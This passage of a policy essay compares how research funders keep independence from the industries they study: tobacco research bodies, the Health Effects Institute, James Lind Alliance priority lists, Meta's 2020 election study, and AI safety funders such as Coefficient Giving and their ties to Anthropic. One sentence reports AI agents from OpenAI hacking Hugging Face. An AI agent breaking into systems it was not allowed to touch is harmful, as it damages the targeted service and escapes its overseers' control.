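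Refusing the money had a downside, because smoking kills millions of people a year and the pledge came to nearly $1 billion. If the foundation had found a better way to help people quit, health officials who had promised to avoid it would have been slower to use the discovery. The arrangement ended early, with a final payment of $122.5 million from the company in 2023, and the foundation later renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking.

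### Which differences mattered

The table sets out the main differences between the two older bodies.

| | Health Effects Institute | Council for Tobacco Research |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A regulator and the companies it regulates | Cigarette companies |
| Who controls appointments | A board that both sides have accepted | The industry |
| Who controls the topics | Scientists and staff, with advice from both sides | The scientific board for ordinary grants, and lawyers for special projects |
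| Duty to publish | Every result | No general duty |

Two cases cannot prove which of these differences was decisive, but we can ask whether each one would have prevented what went wrong at the Council.

A duty to publish would have helped with unwelcome results. Kessler's findings include the suppression of research, according to Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009). But the duty would not have helped with the asthma studies, because the industry would have been glad to see them published.

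Independent appointments would not have been enough either, because they matter only if the appointees control all of the funding. Even if the Council had filled its scientific board with the industry's fiercest critics, the lawyers could still have funded special projects without consulting them.

Control of the topics would have had more effect than control over who received the grants. If the Council had had to announce its topics and hold an open competition for every grant, the lawyers could not have picked scientists privately, but the companies might still have announced competitions on asthma and damp and none on smoke.

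A second funder with opposed interests, such as a health agency paying half the bill, would probably have asked why nobody was studying smoke, and could have withdrawn publicly if it did not like the answer. It would also have made the other safeguards harder to remove, since the companies could not have quietly changed the rules on their own. Having such a funder seems the most important of the four differences. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World had none, so one company could end its funding, however good its rules might have been.

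The funders' interests have to be opposed. A joint safety fund paid for by rival AI companies would not meet this condition, just as the tobacco research body funded by six rival cigarette makers did not. A fund that combines company and government money, as the UK's Alignment Project does, is closer to the HEI model, provided that the government wants to know the answers.

### The case against the Health Effects Institute

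HEI's protections are strongest once it has chosen a topic. Before that, its sponsors have a good deal of influence. They help identify the research needs in its five-year plan and can comment on draft calls for proposals. Greenbaum openly describes the model as one in which sponsors contribute to priorities but don't help select, oversee or review studies. A critic could reply that the tobacco industry did its damage by influencing research priorities.

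Opposed sponsors protect against this only when they disagree. Suppose a researcher wanted to know how many deaths resulted from the EPA's failure to notice a carmaker breaking emission rules. The answer might embarrass both sponsors, and if neither proposed the question, outsiders would have no rejected proposal to point to. HEI could reduce this risk by publishing the topics it considered and dropped.

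The firewall also has gaps. Sponsors' employees can join visits to researchers' laboratories and review HEI's special reports if they have expertise that others lack. They can also sit on a committee that advises on new technologies, though it has no part in choosing studies. These exceptions resemble the waivers on drug advisory committees and have the same justification. Requiring both sides to accept every director also has a drawback, because it favors candidates who have never seriously displeased either side.

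Opponents of regulation complain instead that a body that got half its money from the EPA was checking the EPA's own evidence. Supporters of regulation could object to the delay. The reanalysis took more than three years from Harvard's letter to the final report, and an industry that wanted to postpone regulation could ask for a reanalysis every time. Here the EPA had issued its limits before the work began, so the reanalysis did not delay them.

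Congress had early doubts about HEI. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), published within six years of HEI's founding, examined HEI's structure, the credibility of its research and whether it had reduced disputes between the two sides. Much of the public information about how HEI works still comes from HEI itself.

Its publications are better evidence. In February 2025 it published a study led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, which found that national limits on exhaust fumes had probably reduced harm to newborns. Vehicle makers, who have to pay to meet those limits, helped fund the study. The study also found that local measures against traffic congestion had made little difference to birth outcomes, a result that would have disappointed campaigners for cleaner air.

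In 2025, HEI published 17 major reports and began a new five-year plan. But its funding has become less balanced between its funders. The table shows its largest sources of income, as reported in Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

| Source | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
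| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |

The EPA still supplied more than half of the total income in the second year, but most of its money was for a separate program on oil and gas production. Excluding the energy contracts, the EPA's share of the combined government and industry money fell from 45% to 30%. HEI also spent about $2.5 million more than it received, and its net assets fell to $5.9 million.

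In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI another $15 million for air pollution research until August 2030, according to HigherGov, a website that tracks federal spending. That is $3 million a year, so industry will remain the larger funder of the core program unless its contributions fall. The award shows that HEI still had support in an administration that was cutting similar work. Wittenberg (2025) reported that month, in *RFK Jr. Wants More Air Pollution Research*, that the EPA had closed its own leading laboratory for studying how air pollution affects people.

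Wittenberg also reported that the EPA was rewriting its rules to allow more emissions. The record of the new grant lists "American auto jobs" and "American energy dominance" among the agency's funding goals, alongside clean air. HEI's design depends on the regulator wanting to know about harm that the companies would prefer to ignore. If the EPA now hopes for the same answers as the vehicle makers, HEI's funders would no longer have the opposing interests that made its funding credible, even if it returned to an exact half-and-half split.

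## Letting patients and clinicians choose research questions

The Health Effects Institute keeps its sponsors out of grant decisions, but it still asks them what research they need. The James Lind Alliance, a British nonprofit initiative founded in 2003, asks patients, their carers, and clinicians the same question. It brings them together in "priority setting partnerships", each of which agrees on ten questions that researchers should answer next about an illness or a type of care. The Alliance gets its money from a government research funder and has helped to run more than 200 partnerships, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*. These partnerships try to pick research topics, a step that funders usually take before expert grant panels choose among proposals.

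### From 1,299 questions to ten

Two charities started a partnership on children's cancer in 2019. Aldiss, Hollis and colleagues (2023), in *Research priorities for children's cancer*, describe how it went:

1. The charities formed a steering group. The James Lind Alliance recommends equal representation of patients, carers and clinicians, but this group had five parents, one adult survivor and about three times as many professionals and charity staff. An adviser from the Alliance chaired the meetings.
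2. The charities paid for the work. Partnerships cannot take money from anyone with a commercial interest in the topic, and the Alliance expects participants to be open about their vested interests, as *Commentary on Patient Advocacy and Research Priorities in Olfactory and Gustatory Disorders* notes.
3. In an online survey, 488 people submitted 1,299 questions. About 60% of them were relatives or friends of a patient, 30% were professionals, and 10% were patients or survivors.
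4. The steering group removed 139 submissions as unclear or out of scope and merged the rest into 108 questions. A researcher then searched for existing evidence. Four questions already had answers and three were under study, which left 101.
5. In a second survey, 327 people each chose up to 15 questions. The team counted the votes of patients, relatives and professionals separately, so that the parents could not outvote everyone else, and kept each group's top ten. Because the lists overlapped, this came to 21 questions.
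6. Children had their own surveys and a workshop, where eight of them agreed on a top five. Two of the five were new, which brought the total to 23.
7. In November 2022, 15 professionals, six relatives and four young survivors met for a day. They ranked the questions in small groups, swapped groups and ranked them again, then settled the final order together.
8. The partnership published the list and took it to funders.

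Patients influenced the outcome, even though professionals were in the majority at the end. A question about chronic fatigue and pain after treatment ranked 11th until two young survivors argued for it and the workshop voted to move it into the top ten. Participants also moved questions up when they learned that children had chosen them. A different group on a different day might not have made these changes. Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues warn in *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership* (2020) that uncertainties in the process may affect which questions reach a top ten.

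The results also depend on who responds. Most respondents in the children's cancer surveys were White, and relatively few were male. No family doctor answered the first survey, although family doctors are often the first to see a child with symptoms.

One rejected submission was "Why does paediatric cancer research receive so very little funding?" The steering group thought the question was important but removed it because research could not answer it. The partnership could therefore rank questions within childhood cancer, but not say whether childhood cancer deserved more money than other diseases.

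### What patients want and what researchers study

The Alliance's founders were responding partly to a 2000 study of knee arthritis, which found that the vast majority of published treatment studies tested drugs, while patients and clinicians wanted better evidence on surgery, physiotherapy and ways of coping. In *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research* (2015), Crowe, Fenton and colleagues looked for the same mismatch across medicine. They counted the treatments mentioned in the priorities of the first 14 partnerships and in random samples of trials that recruited in the UK and were registered between 2003 and 2012. The table uses the corrected figures they published six months later.

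| Type of treatment | Partnerships' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and similar products | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Everything else, such as exercise, psychological therapy and social care | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Even in non-commercial trials, drugs made up twice as large a share of the treatments tested as of the treatments in the partnerships' priorities, so removing company money would close only part of the gap. Crowe and colleagues suggest that drug trials are easier to design, and that some questions never occur to researchers. For example, the asthma partnership revealed strong interest in breathing exercises, and a funder then paid for a trial of them.

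The comparison is rough, though, because the trials could be about any condition, while the partnerships covered only 14, including tinnitus and pressure ulcers, where drugs may have less to offer. Iain Chalmers, one of the coauthors, had also helped to found the Alliance. But *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities*, a review of research on kidney patients, found a similar mismatch, with only about 20% of clinical research addressing the top ten priorities of patients on or near dialysis.

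### Whether the money followed

The James Lind Alliance's *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research* found that 17% of the questions in the top-ten lists it analysed had led to funded research. The figure is 45% if earlier steps count, such as a funder drafting a brief for researchers. Some of these questions would presumably have been funded without a list, so the partnerships' own effect is probably smaller.

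Researchers who set their own priorities seem to have had more success. In 2015 a network of researchers in children's emergency medicine drew up a list of research questions by asking only its own members, who would also do the work. Its studies have since addressed most of the items on the list. The network later acknowledged that it had left out patients and families, and that its members may have favored their own research.

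*Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance* (Bish, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) compares the children's cancer list with 452 studies that British funders supported between January 2020 and July 2025, at a total cost of £113 million. Some studies count toward more than one question.

| Rank | Question (shortened) | Studies | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effective and kinder treatments | 365 | £94.2 million |
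| 2 | Why children get cancer, and prevention | 73 | £16.6 million |
| 3 | Psychological, practical and financial support | 8 | £0.7 million |
| 4 | Faster diagnosis | 15 | £2.6 million |
| 5 | Why cancer returns | 44 | £9.6 million |
| 6 | A better experience in hospital | 0 | £0 |
| 7 | Information for families | 7 | £1.0 million |
| 8 | Life after treatment | 14 | £1.8 million |
| 9 | Treatment closer to home | 3 | £0.2 million |
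| 10 | Chronic fatigue and pain | 8 | £2.0 million |

The children's first choice, a better experience in hospital, received nothing. Better food and internet may depend more on a larger hospital budget than on research, but the list also included open visiting and family involvement, which researchers could study.

These figures cannot show what effect the list had, because the period begins almost three years before the final workshop. The large sum for kinder treatments is also less impressive than it looks, because the workshop deliberately chose broad questions that could cover many others. Every one of the 452 studies matched at least one of the 23 questions. If any study would match a list, a funder can claim to follow it without changing what it funds. The questions that received no funding are more informative, because their absence is hard to explain away.

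Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, interviewed 20 people with knowledge of 25 partnerships. Researchers told them that a top ten list helped to justify studies they already planned. Nobody reported that a researcher had changed plans or dropped a project because of one. Charities used the lists, but none of those interviewed had decided to fund only the listed priorities. The Lyme disease partnership could not recruit a clinical researcher to its steering group, and seven years later no research in the UK had addressed its questions.

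A published top ten is weak evidence that a funder is impartial, because a self-serving funder could pay for a partnership, praise the result and keep funding the same research. It would be much harder to fake a promise, made before the first survey, to spend a fixed share of the budget on whichever questions ranked highest.

### Experts rank AI safety research

The nearest equivalents in AI safety have relied on experts. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical research. A committee of eight academics had written a draft based on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, and on existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. After several rounds of comments from participants, the draft became *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*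 (2025).

The contributors included staff of all three companies, as well as Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Others worked for funders, such as ARIA and the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences, or for governments, universities and nonprofits. They took part as individuals, but all had a professional affiliation, so nobody had a role like the one parents had in the cancer partnership.

The document sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release, but does not rank the topics. A funder could learn from it that interpretability and misinformation both matter, but not which to fund first.

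A second meeting in May 2026 brought together participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse. It also groups the research that experts consider most urgent under seven unranked headings, from cyberattacks to loss of control. The contributors hope that it will "inform research funding", but funders can ignore it, just as they can ignore a top ten.

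A skeptic might expect a consensus that includes companies to leave out whatever would embarrass all of them. The emphasis on areas of "mutual interest", where companies lose little by cooperating, gives some support to this worry. But the 2026 edition also calls for research on sexual abuse images and on chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs. It also says, probably more bluntly than companies would have on their own, that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

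O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) did produce a ranking in *Expert Survey*. They worked with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and drew up a list of 105 research areas from the literature and conversations with about 15 experts. They then invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written relevant papers, to take the survey, and 53 (about 10%) responded. Of those who described themselves, roughly half were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry or at nonprofits. The survey was anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many worked for the leading AI companies. It did not seek out funders as a group.

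Respondents rated areas they knew about from 1 to 5 on two scales. Importance meant how far they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant how far they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The score was:

promise = average importance × average tractability

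Forecasting how new abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). But only three people rated its importance, and if one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have scored 18.4 and ranked sixth. Monitoring of AI agents, which ranked fourth, had nine ratings on each scale and unusually strong agreement, so its ranking is more reliable.

O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas that had too few ratings, including everything under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. Critics who think the field neglects present harms would see those omissions as another example. The respondents were also rating areas in which they had expertise, and perhaps often their own work. All but one rated at least one area highly on both scales, which O'Brien and colleagues call a strong signal for funders, but researchers could be expected to say that something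 in their field was worth funding.

Some funding was already going to similar topics. Open Philanthropy had invited proposals in 21 areas, including research on whether models can hide dangerous behavior, and planned to spend $40 million on them. The call for proposals closed in April 2025, a month before the survey came out, so the published ranking cannot have prompted it.

### What the public could rank

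O'Brien and colleagues recommend involving the public in future rankings. One objection is that most people don't know whether interpretability is more promising than training models to debate each other, so they would have to guess or repeat what they last heard from an expert.

But parents and the other participants in the cancer partnership asked for treatments that work and do less damage, and left researchers to decide how to find them. An AI safety funder could divide the work similarly. Members of the public would rank harms, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicide, a terrorist getting help with a biological weapon, or a company losing control of its AI system. Experts would estimate how likely each harm is and which research could prevent it.

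The expert survey mixed technical judgments with value judgments. Whether a line of research would reduce a risk is a technical question, but someone also had to decide that 100 deaths counted as severe harm and that widespread discrimination did not if it killed nobody and cost less than $10 billion. Machine learning researchers have no special authority to decide which harms count as severe.

Experts can still distort the public's priorities when turning them into projects. Staley and colleagues describe a partnership on young people's mental health that asked how parenting styles affect treatment. Funders thought the question was about parents who were mentally ill themselves. In another case, a funder responded to a question about incontinence in disabled children by requesting a survey of what the health service did. Parents pointed out that this would miss everything families did at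 home, and two of them joined the research team. So if members of the public ranked AI harms, some of them should also check the projects that experts proposed in response.

The comparison with medicine is weakest for unprecedented dangers. Parents of children with cancer know things about the illness that researchers do not, but nobody has lived through a permanent loss of control over AI. A public panel would depend on a briefing, and whoever wrote it could influence the panel's choices. Groups that disagree about the danger could write the briefing together, much as vehicle makers and their regulator must both accept the Health Effects Institute's directors.

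Ranking harms could also leave basic research underfunded, because such research may help with many problems without being the obvious answer to any of them. One partnership leader told Staley and colleagues that some basic science questions "were never going to be brought up" by patients and clinicians. A funder could reserve part of its budget for basic research and let experts choose the projects, as long as it announced the size of that share before the public voted.

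## Outside academics in Meta's study of the 2020 US election

Even when patients or the public choose the research questions, someone has to fund the research and supply the data. In social media research, that is often the company under study. In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, funded a large study of how its platforms affected the US presidential election. Meta let unpaid outside academics decide how to analyze the data and what to write. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor who observed the project for three years, judged the results trustworthy but found that Meta had influenced which questions the academics could ask.

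### What Meta and the academics agreed

Meta's own researchers were already studying similar questions. In an interview for Hendrix's *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023), Wagner said that they wanted outsiders to find their work credible, and that he thought this was the main reason for inviting academics.

The founders of Social Science One, which arranges research partnerships with companies, recommended two professors to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. The professors, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, then chose 15 more researchers. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the professors could only choose people who had already worked with Meta through Social Science One. Wagner concedes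 that one could call these researchers "pre-vetted by Meta", although some were longtime critics of the company.

Facebook (2020) announced the terms that August. The table compares them with later accounts from Wagner and from *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), one of the project's first papers.

| Facebook's promise | What happened |
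|---|---|
| It would not pay the academics | They took no money from Meta, which paid for the study |
| It could review papers but not reject them | Meta could not block any results, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis plan and the text |
| Both sides would register their plans in advance | They registered the analysis plan before the data were available |
| An independent observer would report on the process | Wagner published his assessment in *Science* in 2023 |
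| It would not restrict the academics' questions | Meta turned down some of their ideas |

The academics had less access to data because they refused payment from Meta. Researchers who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them handle the raw data. Stroud and Tucker's team did not, so they could check the code and watch Meta's staff run it on a shared screen, but they never had individual users' raw data on their own computers. They also needed their own money for research assistants and a public relations firm, expenses that Wagner thinks many researchers in other countries could not afford.

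### The first results

The first four papers came out in July 2023. Three were experiments that changed what some people saw in their feeds around the election:

- One showed people the newest posts first instead of the posts that the algorithm chose. It used data from more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.
- One removed posts that other people had reshared.
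- One, with 23,377 users, showed some of them fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. These posts made up 36% of what the treated group saw and 54% of what the control group saw.

None of the experiments detected a change in political polarization. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects as small as 0.12 standard deviations on each of eight measures of political attitudes. The fourth paper covered 208 million users and found that liberals and conservatives saw largely different political news (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

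Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful" polarization, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. Wagner replied that nobody serious had claimed social media was the only cause. He also thought an election was probably the least likely time to find a fall in polarization. Meta had wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but Stroud and Tucker objected and the company waited.

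### Independence by permission

Wagner sat in on 350 online meetings, read emails and drafts, and held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team. He concluded that the studies were "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking". But he described the academics' freedom as "independence by permission" and did not recommend the project as a model.

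The academics needed Meta's approval for their experiments. Early on, some wanted to invent new kinds of feed and test whether these would reduce polarization or help people believe true things. Meta refused, but it allowed experiments that used existing options, such as deactivating an account or putting the newest posts first.

Meta also decided which data to provide. One team asked for data on who follows whom, which Meta would not supply for individual users. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data after all, because another team on the project had a different kind. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. He could not tell whether the network data was an example of this or a misunderstanding. He found Meta's researchers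 eager to help with methods.

Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers expected the experiments to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing those first. Wagner says in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* that this could be read as an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring. But experiments were also quicker to analyze and easier to publish in a leading journal, and the academics agreed to the order. They could instead have started with a broad study of how information spreads on Facebook, and that study's lead author needed the paper to get tenure.

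Any of these decisions could be innocent, since Meta has legal duties to protect its users' privacy and building a new kind of feed takes engineers' time. Together, though, they steered the project toward testing existing features rather than exploring whether Facebook could work differently. Meta can use a finding that removing a feature changes nobody's attitudes to argue against regulation, whereas if a redesigned feed made people less hostile, regulators might ask why Meta had not adopted it.

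### The feed changed during the experiment

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) found that during the experiments, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed to limit misinformation about voter fraud. These changes were most problematic for the experiment that put the newest posts first, because its control group used the algorithm that Meta was changing.

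In that experiment, the algorithm's feed had 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources than the newest-first feed, which made the algorithm look protective. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. They concluded that the temporary changes might explain a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent benefit.

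A rough calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose the changes caused the whole drop, took effect on election day and did not touch the newest-first feed. They would then have covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If people saw similar amounts of content each day, the normal algorithm's feed would have contained this much untrustworthy content, as a fraction of the amount in the newest-first feed:

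0.591 / (40/91 + 51/91 × 0.76) = 0.68

The normal algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content, but the difference would have been 32% instead of 41%. The true figure could be higher or lower, partly because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently.

The changes' effect on the polarization finding is harder to judge. If they made the control group's feed calmer than usual, replacing that feed was less likely to reduce hostility. The experiment may then have underestimated how much the normal algorithm divides people, but we can't determine this from its results.

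Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the changes to putting filters on factories only while somebody measures the pollution. The comparison describes the effect fairly, but it suggests a motive that nobody has shown. Meta was trying to contain false claims about the election, and the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured lasted until March 2021, more than two months after the experiment ended. Still, a company could make such changes to improve its results. The academics had to register their plans, while Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm.

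Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which reposts a Wall Street Journal report. Meta and the academics both said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. The paper had warned that a different ranking system might have given different results. But none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency changes, according to *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, a response from critics of the project. If Meta did tell the academics about the changes, they share responsibility for leaving them out.

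*Science* decided the paper did not need a correction. Instead, it published an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), so that people who cited the paper would know about the concerns.

The critics also object to the academics' use of Meta's tools for classifying users and posts. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, strongly deny that they and their colleagues let Meta control how they coded their variables. Nyhan and colleagues relied on an internal Facebook tool to estimate people's politics, but they compared its estimates with what users reported about themselves. That is a reasonable check on accuracy, although anyone repeating the study from scratch would still need the tool.

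### What the safeguards left to Meta

The academics seem to have had real control over the analysis. Bak-Coleman and colleagues criticize the statistical test in a later paper, on an experiment in which people were paid to stay off Facebook or Instagram before the election.

Among those who left, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6%. This was statistically significant before correcting for the testing of several outcomes (p = 0.015), but not after (p = 0.076). Such corrections are good practice when a study measures many outcomes, for the same reason that medical trials have to name a primary outcome. Meta had used looser tests in its own studies of Facebook's benefits, but the project's terms left the decision about corrections to the academics.

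The choice of questions had no similar protection. Facebook had promised in 2020 that it would not restrict "the questions they've asked", yet Meta had to approve every experimental design. Preregistration recorded only the approved plans. Outsiders could check whether the academics had tested each registered hypothesis, but could not learn from the preregistrations about the new feeds that Meta had refused to build. Heiss and Freiling (2026) note in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* that a preregistered study can still be biased if a company has influenced its questions or data.

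Outsiders know about the refusals mainly because of Wagner. Letting him watch and publish was riskier for Meta than leaving the academics unpaid, and it is better evidence of good faith, since he later advised against copying the project. But Wagner had no way of knowing what Meta's staff kept to themselves. Meta could have helped by publishing a dated list of the experiments and data requests it turned down, with its reasons. An AI company could publish a similar list of the requests it turns down from outside researchers who want to study its models, including evaluators who work inside the company.

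### Access since the study

By May 2025 the project had published six of about 17 planned papers, according to Iyer. Another paper, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, found no detectable effects from removing political ads for six weeks before the election. According to Princeton University, other researchers can apply to use the project's data through a secure system run by a University of Michigan archive. They can then check the analysis, but they can't answer questions that need data Meta never supplied.

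The project did not lead to wider access. Meta has closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers relied on, and as of September 2024 its last update to the dataset that Bagchi and colleagues used was in 2022. In November 2025 Tucker and a colleague wrote that platforms rarely collaborate on such experiments (*Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, 2025, from CSMaP, the research center that Tucker helps to run).

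A newer partnership between Meta and the Center for Open Science has similar limits. Four research teams will get data about teenage users, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the teams cannot ask which posts the teenagers saw, liked or shared. Meta's own research had found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside teams will be unable to test whether such posts do harm, even if they follow their registered plans perfectly.

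Dependence on companies may be affecting the wider field. UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) describes a study that found research with industry ties was more likely to focus on particular topics. Bak-Coleman co-wrote the study, so it is not independent support for his earlier criticisms.

Some researchers have run experiments without the platforms' help. The one Tucker and his colleague were commenting on reordered people's feeds according to how much hostility toward political opponents the posts contained, and it changed how people felt about the other side. This does not contradict the 2020 results, because the experiments tested different changes at different times, but the reordering is close to the kind of redesign that Meta had not let the academics try.

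In Europe, the Digital Services Act gives companies less say over what researchers study. It requires very large platforms to give approved researchers internal data for studying "systemic risks", such as the spread of harmful misinformation. Heiss and Freiling cite early findings from 2024 that many platforms interpreted the rules too narrowly and rejected or delayed applications without clear reasons. A platform that can decide what counts as a risk still has some control over the research agenda, although national regulators now monitor whether it complies.

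## Coefficient Giving, the Long-Term Future Fund and their ties to Anthropic

Meta could influence the election study because it owned the data. Coefficient Giving has similar influence over AI safety research outside the companies because it supplies most of the money. Its main donors were early investors in Anthropic. In 2017, it stopped publishing its staff's personal ties to the organizations it funded. The much smaller Long-Term Future Fund argued about its conflict-of-interest rules in public and closed in 2026.

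### The largest funder in the field

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple have supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Much of that money went to global health and farm animal welfare. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that other donors provided over $200 million in 2025, when the total passed $1 billion.

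In the recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a staff member expected about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to go to AI grants in 2026. That is about 56% of the estimated total for the funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* that have a 2026 figure, down from more than 70% in 2025. The share is falling mainly because Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation are growing quickly.

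One recent grant illustrates Coefficient Giving's influence. In November 2025 it gave $36 million to Redwood Research. The following July, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI asked Redwood and one other outside group to analyze the breach. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that this kind of organization "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

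The second grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 to do mathematical and experimental research on alignment. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* splits the sum into $108 million up front and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far, confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), Berger calls it the funder's largest grant for technical AI safety. The $160 million is slightly more than the roughly $154 million that all the other funders in the *Bulletin* gave in 2025.

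A few people's judgment matters a great deal. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that there are only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. According to the recruitment post, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year.

### What the funder stopped publishing

In its early grant write-ups, Open Philanthropy disclosed relationships between its staff and the people it funded. When it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years in March 2017, it disclosed that Open Philanthropy cofounder Holden Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, an OpenAI researcher who also advised Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board that year. In 2021 the Amodeis and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

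Five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that the organization had changed its views on what information was important to share, and that some disclosures seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees without good reason. Open Philanthropy kept a few that were already under public discussion or that readers needed to understand the case for a grant. Staff still had to tell the people who approved grants about their ties to grantees.

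Privacy is a fair concern, since the OpenAI write-up disclosed who was engaged and who lived with whom. But that information became more important once the Amodeis had their own company, and under the later policy outsiders would have learned it only if the funder had decided that publishing it would be useful.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* now works like this:

1. Each grantmaker keeps a private list of relevant relationships and financial interests, and updates it at least once a year. It covers relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, among others.
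2. The legal team reviews the list and recommends what to do about each conflict, after consulting the funder's leaders.
3. Depending on how serious the conflict is, the grantmaker may have to tell the other people approving the grant, accept an independent reviewer, or withdraw.

The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and bans them from trading certain stocks. An earlier version, Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, included examples that the current one leaves out, such as a grantmaker whose spouse is an executive at a grantee.

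These are sensible rules, but an outsider cannot check whether anyone follows them. Without naming anyone, the funder could publish yearly totals, such as how many grants involved a conflict and how often the grantmaker withdrew. Federal auditors published totals like these for the drug advisory committees. The public summary also omits the donors' own investments.

Coefficient Giving has been more open about its research agenda. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to its call for technical safety proposals, marked its favorite topics with a star. It also marked those for which it had a high bar with a dagger, though few funders reveal which topics they like least. It asked readers of the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, to criticize these priorities.

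But the funder has since closed an open call so that staff could spend more time finding founders and helping them start projects. Its reason was that it had not received good applications to fill some important gaps. The change may well lead to better grants, but it also gives outsiders less to examine, because projects that staff never thought of don't show up as rejected applications.

### The donors' stake in Anthropic

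Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That day the New York Times published an article about Moskovitz, excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). The article describes him as one of the company's earliest investors and puts the couple's original stake at billions of dollars, without giving an exact figure. He had also been a board observer, so he could attend board meetings but not vote.

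In early 2025 the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit. Their spokesman said they did this to avoid personally profiting from selling the shares, but declined to name the nonprofit. Moskovitz said in a statement to the newspaper that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

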